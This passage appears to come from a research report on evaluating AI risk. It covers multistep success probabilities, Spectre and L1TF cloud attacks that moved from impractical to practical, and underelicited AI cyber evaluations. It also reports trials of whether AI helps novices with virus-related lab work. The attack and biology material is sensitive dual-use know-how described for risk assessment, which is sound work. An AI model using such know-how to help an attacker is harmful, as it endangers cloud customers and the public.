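Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering didn't show this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old answers from the record helped models that didn't reason this way. In a separate test, the researchers measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step.

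The experiment is better evidence about why long tasks fail than about how often they fail. The models tested are more than a year old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. They also count any slip as a failure, even one that a model in ordinary use might notice and correct.

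### The multiple-stage fallacy

The product rule can also mislead people who have no test results and have to estimate each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny number. His example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put the chance at 2%, though Trump went on to win. Six stages at 50% each come to 1.6%, so a forecaster can reach a figure that low without strong evidence against any single stage.

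One error is to forget that the probabilities are conditional. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that someone estimating a later stage has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already succeeded. An attacker who has completed five hard steps is probably skilled or facing a weak target, so the sixth step is more likely to succeed than it first seemed.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, but a careful analyst puts each at 80%. The analyst's estimates multiply to an 11% chance that all ten succeed, while the true chance is 60%, so estimates that seemed cautious at every step understate the danger more than fivefold. Leaving out retries and alternative routes lowers the total further. Risk models that multiply estimates for the stages of an attack are prone to all of these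 errors.

The product rule still holds, and a long chain of uncertain steps is unlikely to succeed. One surprising election doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and set the probability too high. If an analyst lists ten routes to a disaster, treats them as independent and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster comes to about 65%. That is far too high if the routes all depend on the same missing skill.

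The best approach is to measure whole tasks directly wherever that is safe. The result already includes the effects of retries, correlations and detours, which the analyst would otherwise have to guess. Measuring the whole task can also require fewer participants. If a model raises the success rate on each of ten steps from 80% to 90%, a trial needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at one step, at the conventional 0.05 significance threshold. Detecting the resulting change in the whole task, from 11% to 35%, takes about 45 people per group.

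Models can do much worse on whole tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. That gap is too large to ignore, though some of it could come from the extrapolation or from internal tasks that nobody could have completed.

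Measuring success on the whole task works badly when success is so rare that a small trial may record none. Results for single steps then show how far the model got and what stopped it. Evaluators can also multiply the success rates for the steps and compare the product with the success rate for the whole task. If the whole-task rate is higher, the model is probably recovering from errors, finding other routes or succeeding on the same easy cases at each step. If it is lower, errors at one step are probably making the next more likely to fail.

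When evaluators can safely test only separate steps, they should report a range of overall success rates under different assumptions about retries and correlation between steps. A single figure, such as 35%, calculated by multiplying the steps' success rates, looks precise only because its assumptions aren't stated.

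## How later work removes obstacles

An attack that fails at one step today may succeed once somebody finds a way past that step. For example, better training data revived website fingerprinting. A finding that an attack does not work in practice therefore applies to the techniques, computers and defences of a particular date, and sometimes it only means that nobody has tried very hard.

### Cloudflare Workers

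Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs customers' programs on its servers through a service called Cloudflare Workers. Operating systems normally keep programs apart by running them in separate processes. To save time and memory, Cloudflare puts thousands of customers' programs in one process and relies on the restrictions of the programming language to separate them. This makes the service a natural target for Spectre, in which an attacker infers secret data from the traces a processor's discarded work leaves in the cache. The attacker has to detect timing differences of a few nanoseconds, so Cloudflare denied customers' programs an accurate clock.

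*Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker could use a clock outside the program instead. The attack read 120 bits an hour. Cloudflare's blog post on the research, also titled *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), explained why a real attack would probably be slower. The researchers had put the "remote" clock on the same machine, which had no other work to do, whereas a real server handles hundreds or thousands of requests at once. They had also read only some bits that should have been inaccessible, without having to find anything worth stealing. A real attack might take days or weeks, by which time the contents of memory would probably have changed.

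Cloudflare didn't want to depend on this argument, so it added a detector that moves suspicious programs into their own processes. The 2021 paper also warned that a slow demonstration often needs only more engineering to become practical.

That warning proved correct. In August 2026, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues reported in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that they had read up to 12 bits a second on Cloudflare's production system with 99.16% accuracy, 360 times faster than the 2021 attack. At that speed, reading 2,048 bits would take under three minutes instead of 17 hours. If errors are independent, a single reading of a 128-bit secret would be entirely correct only about a third of the time, but repeating the reading takes about 11 seconds.

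| Obstacle | In the 2021 research | In the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Running in the same process as the victim | Assumed | Overcome, because the platform usually put the two programs together |
| Limit on running time | Thought to make a stealthy attack infeasible | Overcome, with runs of more than 20 hours |
| Accurate clock | Supplied by the researchers on the same machine | Overcome, using Cloudflare's own services |
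| Noise from other programs | Absent from the speed test | Overcome, though a busy machine slowed the attack |
| Frequent software updates | Left open | Overcome for several versions |
| Cloudflare's detector | Caught the attack | Evaded |
| Finding a useful secret | Not attempted | Overcome for a secret the researchers had planted |

A condition that favours the attacker is unrealistic only if real attackers can't create it, as the example of the clock shows. In 2021, having the clock on the same machine looked like an unrealistic advantage. The later team found that an attacker could arrange this on the real system, and that even a clock more than 1,200 kilometres away could be accurate enough to be useful.

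Some of the progress came from other researchers' published techniques for strengthening faint timing signals. The rest came from features of Cloudflare's platform and weaknesses in the detector. The detector isolated a suspicious program only after the program had finished running, and heavy network activity could make an attack look like ordinary work.

#### Limits of the new result

In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen explain that the researchers owned both the attacking program and the victim, and had planted the login token they stole. The researchers also chose favourable conditions, keeping both programs on one machine and running the tests at night, when its processor was only 10% to 25% busy. An early stage of the attack failed more often when the machine was busier, but an attacker could choose a quiet hour or a server in another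 time zone.

The headline figures for speed and accuracy come from a preparatory test in which Cloudflare's staff supplied a memory address that an attacker would have had to find. Schwarzl and colleagues report similar figures for the theft of the token, which they carried out without this help. Schwarzl and Pedersen work at Cloudflare, so the team may still have known things about the system that an outsider would have had to discover.

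The attack no longer works. Cloudflare has improved the detector, restricted the kind of memory reference the attack relied on, and deployed hardware protection that blocks one customer's program from reading another's memory. Cloudflare doesn't consider these defences complete protection against Spectre, since other variants may get past some of them.

The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness over the previous three years. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the detector had missed the researchers' attack.

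The research dates from 2024 and early 2025, and Cloudflare deployed the hardware protection in September 2025, almost a year before publication. During that time, an outsider relying on published results would have thought the best attack read 120 bits an hour. The delay protected customers, but it also means published results can understate what is already possible.

### Rain

The Rain project, by the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined two processor weaknesses that researchers had known about since 2018. It targeted the commercial cloud, where customers rent virtual machines that may share a physical computer.

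*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues), presented at a leading security conference in May 2026, combined two known weaknesses. L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) lets a virtual machine read data from the fastest cache of some older Intel processors. Removing it completely in software would make computers much slower, so cloud companies tried to keep other customers' data out of that cache whenever an attacker could read it. Half-Spectre is a common pattern in code that can make a processor load secret data, but it gives an attacker no way to read that data. *Rain* used half-Spectre to bring secrets into the cache and L1TF to read them.

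Other researchers had already described the combination in 2019, and one had demonstrated it using a weakness added for the purpose. Even so, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* that documentation for the Linux operating system called the practical risk from the remaining gap "debatable". Google had tried to remove the half-Spectre patterns from the relevant part of Linux in 2020, but the VUSec team found one that was still there.

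There was also a good reason for the lack of concern. An attacker usually has to run a program on the victim's computer before exploiting these weaknesses, and someone who can already do that often has easier ways to steal data. But WHY2025's *Spectre in the real world* (2025), the conference listing for the team's first public talk, explains that cloud companies sell strangers the right to run programs on shared computers. So the obstacle that protects a home computer may not exist in a cloud.

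The researchers stole a private key from a web server on Google's cloud. An attacker with that key could impersonate the website. The researchers succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts on mostly idle machines, in an average of 14.2 hours. Times varied greatly because the first stage could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. They then added heavy disk, network and memory activity, the kind of noise that ruins many laboratory attacks. It made no significant difference, and they succeeded in all ten attempts, in an average of 15.2 hours.

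The attack worked even though roughly half the bytes the researchers read on Google's machines were wrong at the speed they used, about one byte a second. Under the product rule, they would have had almost no chance of reading a 256-byte key correctly. They avoided this problem by checking their results along the way and going back when something didn't fit.

#### Google's and Amazon's defences

| Result | Google | Amazon |
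|---|---|---|
| Bytes read correctly, at about one a second | About 50% | About 95% |
| Access to the host computer's internal data | Yes | Yes |
| Access to other customers' data | Yes, including the private key | No |

Google had an unpublished defence that made the readings less reliable, but the attack could correct for errors. Amazon had removed customers' memory from the part of the system the attack could reach, so the attacker could read accurately but found no customer data. A test of reading accuracy alone would have suggested that Amazon's customers were in more danger than Google's.

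Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, on Amazon's security blog, that customers' data on its current virtualisation system was not at risk. Amazon had an interest in saying so and sponsored part of the research, as CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* notes. The researchers' results support Amazon's statement, though they add that internal data from the host could help an attacker exploit another flaw. Google agreed that its customers had been at direct risk and paid the team $151,515, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. It has since fixed the code pattern and added a defence that works more like Amazon's.

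Cloudflare's experience was similar. Restricting clocks made the attack harder but left the secret within reach, and later researchers overcame the restriction. The hardware protection, by contrast, blocks access to the secret itself. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest evaluators should be more cautious about relying on an obstacle that only makes an attack slower or noisier.

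#### What the researchers did not have to do

For safety, the VUSec team rented whole physical machines and attacked only its own virtual machines. Google and Amazon confirmed that these machines used the same hardware and software as shared ones, and gave the team no inside information, so the setting was realistic in most respects. But the team didn't have to get onto the same computer as a particular victim, and doing so could be a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants one company's key.

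The attack also works only on older processors. Four of Google's 20 types of Intel-based virtual machine may use an affected processor. Cloud companies don't publish how many machines of each type they run, so outsiders can't tell what share of customers was exposed.

### Weak elicitation in AI evaluations

An AI model's failure on an evaluation can also become out of date without any change to the model, if somebody later finds a better way to use the model. The GPT-4 Turbo score mentioned earlier, which rose from 5% to 100%, is an example. The low score came from tests that Meta researchers introduced in April 2024 in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). According to SC Media, no model came close to passing them.

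By June, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown software flaws, had repeated some of the tests with better supporting software. Security Boulevard's *Google’s Project Naptime Aims for AI-Based Vulnerability Research* (2024) reports that the team wanted models to work like human specialists, by forming a hypothesis, testing it and trying again. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 95 percentage points, 66 from the better software and 29 from repeated attempts.

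Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Meta was wrong to treat its results as ruling out dangerous abilities, even though the model turned out not to have them. A test doesn't support a conclusion, even a correct one, if it would have given the same result either way.

Stein-Perlman also compares two evaluators' scores for one model on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR scored it at 0.51. Anthropic scored the next version, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the gap between the evaluators was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two versions. Anthropic says the scores are not directly comparable, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. But a reader who compared METR's score for the older model with Anthropic's for the newer one would wrongly conclude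 that the model had got much worse.

In another of Stein-Perlman's examples, Google DeepMind raised a score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

#### Measuring the effect of a larger budget

More recent studies vary one part of elicitation at a time, usually how much computing a model may use. Evaluators often measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder reports that in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates increased by about 25% when the token budget rose from one million to 10 million.

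AISI points out that a small token budget systematically cuts off the longest tasks, which makes the missing results especially important for judging whether a model could carry out a whole attack. One simulated network attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours or so, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Models made rapid progress on such networks during 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

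A bigger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint testing exercise from 2026, found that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed in one set. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens had minimal effect, and the exercise suggests that the model may have been using its tokens unproductively. The test doesn't rule out gains at 10 or 30 million tokens, or with better tools, but it shows that evaluators can't assume a model would have succeeded with a larger budget just because it ran out of tokens.

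*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that extra computing helped little on HealthBench, a set of health questions, possibly because reasoning can't supply facts a model doesn't know. The paper used only one simple way of organising the models' work, so it describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve.

Based on these studies, evaluators can check a result by increasing the budget until the score stops rising and then trying different tools. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report that. Later discoveries matter most for models whose weights are public, because a developer can't withdraw those models when somebody finds a better way to use them.

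### How often an impractical attack becomes practical

There are reasonable arguments for the opposite view, that most laboratory attacks never matter. VUSec acknowledges that, after eight years of research, security specialists still doubted whether Spectre and related weaknesses were a serious threat in the real world. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Earn $150,000 for L1TF Exploit Leaking Data From Public Cloud* describes the real-world impact of such flaws as minimal. The attacks take rare skills, and an ordinary criminal can usually steal a password more easily.

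The Cloudflare and Rain results are consistent with this view if "matter" means that criminals have used the attack. They show only that two attacks became feasible on real systems, and the discoverers reported both before any known harm occurred. Research can also make an attack matter less. Cloudflare built its detector in response to the slow attack of 2021, and its hardware protection after the fast one. If nobody ever uses either attack, these defences may be part of the reason.

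A lack of known victims is also weak evidence when an attack is hard to detect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals are using some attack. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if monitoring would catch them 90% of the time, but only to about 9.5% if monitoring would catch them 5% of the time. The VUSec team ran its experiments on Google's and Amazon's clouds for months and neither company detected them, so the 5% detection rate may be closer to the truth for attacks like Rain.

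These cases don't show how often impractical attacks become practical. Cloudflare Workers and Rain are included because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how many other attacks failed. Two successes would be a rate of 50% among four attacks but 0.5% among 400. Stein-Perlman's examples have the same weakness. He calls them cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, so Meta's tests don't justify applying a correction factor to every AI evaluation score.

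To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list the attacks that looked impractical at a certain date, before knowing what happened to them, and follow them all for a fixed period. Many would probably have no later result. Suppose that, out of 100 such attacks, five later worked in the field, 15 failed when retested, and 80 were never retested. The share that could have worked is then between 5% and 85%. Among the 20 retested attacks it is 25%, but that may be a poor guide to the rest, because researchers prefer to retest attacks they expect to work and seldom publish failed attempts.

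## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Measuring uplift requires a trial that compares people working with AI to people working without it. Several groups have now run such trials in biology, where much of the worry is that models will help beginners. The largest trial in a physical laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a whole series of core tasks. A trial of computer-based tasks, using models of the same generation, found that AI more than tripled participants' accuracy.

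### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat model and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. If participants chose for themselves, the most technical might pick AI, and their success would look like an effect of the AI. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including unmeasured ones, though small groups can still end up unequal. The comparison group usually has internet access, because a real beginner would have it too.

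Researchers also register the main outcome before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick the most striking of the dozens of numbers a trial produces. The people who score the results shouldn't know which group a sample came from, a precaution called blinding. Blinding isn't possible for participants, who know whether they are using a chatbot, so some of the effect may come from their expectations.

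The result is often a risk ratio, a term from medicine that here means the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Another set of participants would have given a slightly different ratio, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of trials. A narrow interval around 1 is good evidence that AI makes little difference, while a wide interval that includes 1 is inconclusive.

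### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience in the main methods. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

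The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

Participants attempted five tasks. Three of these formed a core series that modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The researchers stated only the goal of each task, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

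Two couriers, who took no part in the marking or analysis, mixed the groups' samples together so that the markers couldn't tell who had used AI. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the sessions ended, but before they knew which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured one group.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
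|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

#### Nine completions

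The bottom row is based on four people who completed the task with AI and five who completed it without. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The interval is wide enough to include AI cutting the chance of completion by three-quarters or more than doubling it. If a thousand beginners tried under the same conditions, AI could lead to anywhere from about 100 fewer completions to about 70 more.

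The researchers chose the sample size on the assumption that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (the chance of finishing divided by the chance of not finishing). They would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

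The result is still evidence against very large effects, because the interval is well short of the fivefold ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest worrying effect. Most experts and forecasters had expected AI to help more, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial.

#### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this task with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a single significant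 result could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. It treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so a clear result on one task makes the estimates for the others more precise. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range.) The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%. The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is more useful for deciding what a later trial should look for than for testing whether AI helps.

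The 1.42 also applies to a single task. Under the product rule, if AI had that effect on each of three tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing them all by 2.9. The model's estimate for the actual core sequence was lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), probably because AI seemed to help little with assembling DNA.

The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, all except the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17, apparently counting only the core tasks.) This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people appear at every step and nobody gets credit for a later step in a task without the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started tends to stay ahead. The count is good evidence that AI helped people start and get further, but weak evidence that it helped them finish.

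### Multiplying the task success rates

The trial allows a check of the product rule on people doing practical work. If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, the chances of completing all three would be:

With AI: 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2.0%

Internet alone: 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.2%

At those rates, two or three people in the whole trial would have completed the sequence, but nine did. The products also give a ratio of 1.6 in favour of AI, whereas the observed ratio was 0.79. The trial was too small to rule out either ratio.

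Some of the dependence between tasks came from the rules. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so multiplying all three success rates counts cell growing twice. Leaving out the cell-growing rate raises the expected number of completions to about four. Dropouts also create dependence, because someone who leaves in the second week fails every later task. But even among the 128 regular attenders, the same calculation gives only four or five expected completions, and all nine people who finished were in this group.

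The remaining excess probably reflects differences between people. For example, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at growing cells, and the same ability may have helped with the other tasks. Luck may also have played a part. Among regular attenders, chance alone would produce at least the four completions observed in the AI group about one time in five, and at least the five in the internet group about one time in fifty.

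Nine completions are too few to show whether AI made success at one task more or less dependent on success at another. The calculation also can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of limited time. Participants divided their hours among the tasks, so spending a long time on one left less for the others, which would make success at all three less likely.

The three tasks were also independent of each other. The researchers supplied what people needed for each, so nobody had to produce the virus from DNA they had assembled badly. In a real project, an early mistake could spoil a later step even for someone skilled at it.

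### Biology tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect.

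The design was less strict than in the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, usually on one task each. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, switched between the two conditions from task to task. This lets researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, but ten people is a small sample for results covering six of the eight sets.

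AI helped on seven sets. On questions about human pathogens, for example, it raised accuracy from 10% to 41%. The exception was a long virology exercise, in which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect AI gave no advantage here because they had given participants the key scientific paper, which left less to search for. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding information faster, and a comparison group with better sources might have done as well without AI. Missing instructions and some refusals by the models also make this exercise harder to interpret.

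Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while participants with AI averaged 25%. The participants may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. An attacker who can hand the whole task to a model might therefore get more from it than these participants did.

Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time, so the result doesn't show that a model turns a beginner into an expert.

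### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

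On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After second attempts, the paper gives totals of four with AI and three without, although its description of the internet group's attempts adds up to only two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may partly explain some of the successes.

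Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend splitting a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, regardless of how they did on earlier ones. Close observation reveals things that a success rate doesn't show. In an earlier version of the study, for example, a model that could see and speak told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

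Trials assign people at random because people vary, and describing how people used AI can't show how many of them would have succeeded without it. Researchers can combine random assignment with description, as the larger laboratory trial did by recording each person's steps and conversations with the models as well as the final results.

The Los Alamos team also recommends tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that there is room for AI to improve the results. But if hardly anyone succeeds with AI either, as in the core sequence, researchers have too few successes to compare. Larger pilot studies would help them choose a task of suitable difficulty.

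### Why results on screen and at the bench differ

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | Whole procedure, first attempt | 20% | 60% |

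The two bigger trials used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the large effect on the computer-based tasks. Safety filters can't explain the weak effect in the laboratory either, because the researchers had switched them off. The safeguards were on in the computer-based trial, but about 90% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

Part of the contrast comes from measuring uplift as a ratio rather than as a difference in percentage points. AI raised accuracy on the computer-based tasks by about 12 points and success at growing cells by about 14 points, though the second figure is very uncertain (its interval runs from −2 to 28). The ratio is much larger for the computer-based tasks because so few people succeeded at them without AI. When 55% of people already succeed without AI, no model can raise the success rate to more than about 1.8 times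 that level.

Laboratory work also differs from answering questions on a screen, where a model can often supply the whole answer. About 80% of AI users in the computer-based trial reported getting direct answers to key questions, but at the bench a person still has to recognise the equipment, carry out the advice and work out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which existing benchmarks may miss. Professionals seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

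#### Wrong advice

People learn hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, by doing and watching. Its importance might explain why both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, though the models also gave bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. They looked at how people chose the right components for the DNA task, which can be done entirely on a computer before starting at the bench. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

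However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong components, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempts. The success rate at the bench was 41% when measured against those 29, compared with 21% against all 56.

The reanalysis suggests that better advice could have let more people finish, even with the same practical skills. But the 41% may overstate what the others could have done, since people who choose the right components are probably also better at lab work. The reanalysis also doesn't show that AI made people's choices worse. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though their measure had the weakness described above.

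### What pushes the estimates up or down

The conditions of the laboratory trial differ from those of a real attempt in both directions.

| Condition in the laboratory trial | Likely effect on the estimated chance of a real attacker's success |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, equipment and materials supplied | Too high |
| No need to avoid detection | Too high |
| Separate, partly simplified tasks | Too high |
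| No safety classifiers | Too high, unless the attacker can avoid them |
| 156 hours in total, with no study outside sessions | Too low for a patient attacker |
| No help from other people | Too low for an attacker with contacts |
| Inexperienced use of AI | Too low for a practised user |
| Models since replaced | Too low for someone using current models |

These conditions can affect uplift differently from success. Supplying a laboratory raises success rates in both groups, which inflates the difference between them but, in the simple bottleneck formula, doesn't change their ratio. However, the trial misses some of AI's uplift if AI would also have helped people find suppliers or set up equipment. Free retries can also hide uplift, because people without AI may catch up by trial and error. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four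 without.

The effect of participants' inexperience with AI is harder to judge. METR notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Anthropic's models. People who uploaded more images or used AI more weren't noticeably better at growing cells. Training might still help, since people may have turned to AI most when they were struggling. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects.

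### Running trials while models change

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies in biology and other fields. Only one worked at an AI company, and two of the paper's co-authors also worked on the laboratory trial. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems researchers face than of how common those problems are.

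One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes nobody tested. Another worried that if the tasks in a cybersecurity study aren't realistic, the uplift it measures won't matter. The participants may also be unrealistic, because researchers can't recruit actual attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives.

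It is also difficult to keep the comparison group from using AI, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Practitioners suggest offering an amnesty at the end of a study, so that people who broke the rules say so and researchers can exclude their data.

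Developers can also change a model during a study without telling anyone. One practitioner noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name hadn't changed. The change was open in the laboratory trial, where participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. If everyone in the AI group gets a new model at once, the comparison remains fair, but the result reflects a mixture of models. According to Paskov and colleagues, access to fixed versions could make such studies more rigorous, but this depends on developers' cooperation.

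People's skill with AI changes as well. A trial measures how much a model helps people at their current level of skill, but a company deciding whether to release the model may need to know how much it will help them after years of practice. Researchers could estimate this better by training some participants much more thoroughly and reporting their results separately.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million that METR gives for two leading biology benchmarks. METR considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

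METR proposes running benchmarks on every new model, and running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. Each trial gives only one point of comparison, so several trials with models of different ability would be needed to show how laboratory success changes as benchmark scores rise. The plan relies on companies being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result. METR acknowledges that it doesn't suit irreversible releases, such as models with public weights.

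No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest substitute is the reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a new trial could find more uplift.

As a rough calculation, if all 60 people who requested materials had used the right components and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the DNA task. In the trial, 16% of the AI group and 18% of the group without AI completed it. The 32% estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at lab work. Even if it were right, a trial of the same size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference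 between the groups at the conventional 0.05 threshold.

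## Simulated networks compared with real intrusions

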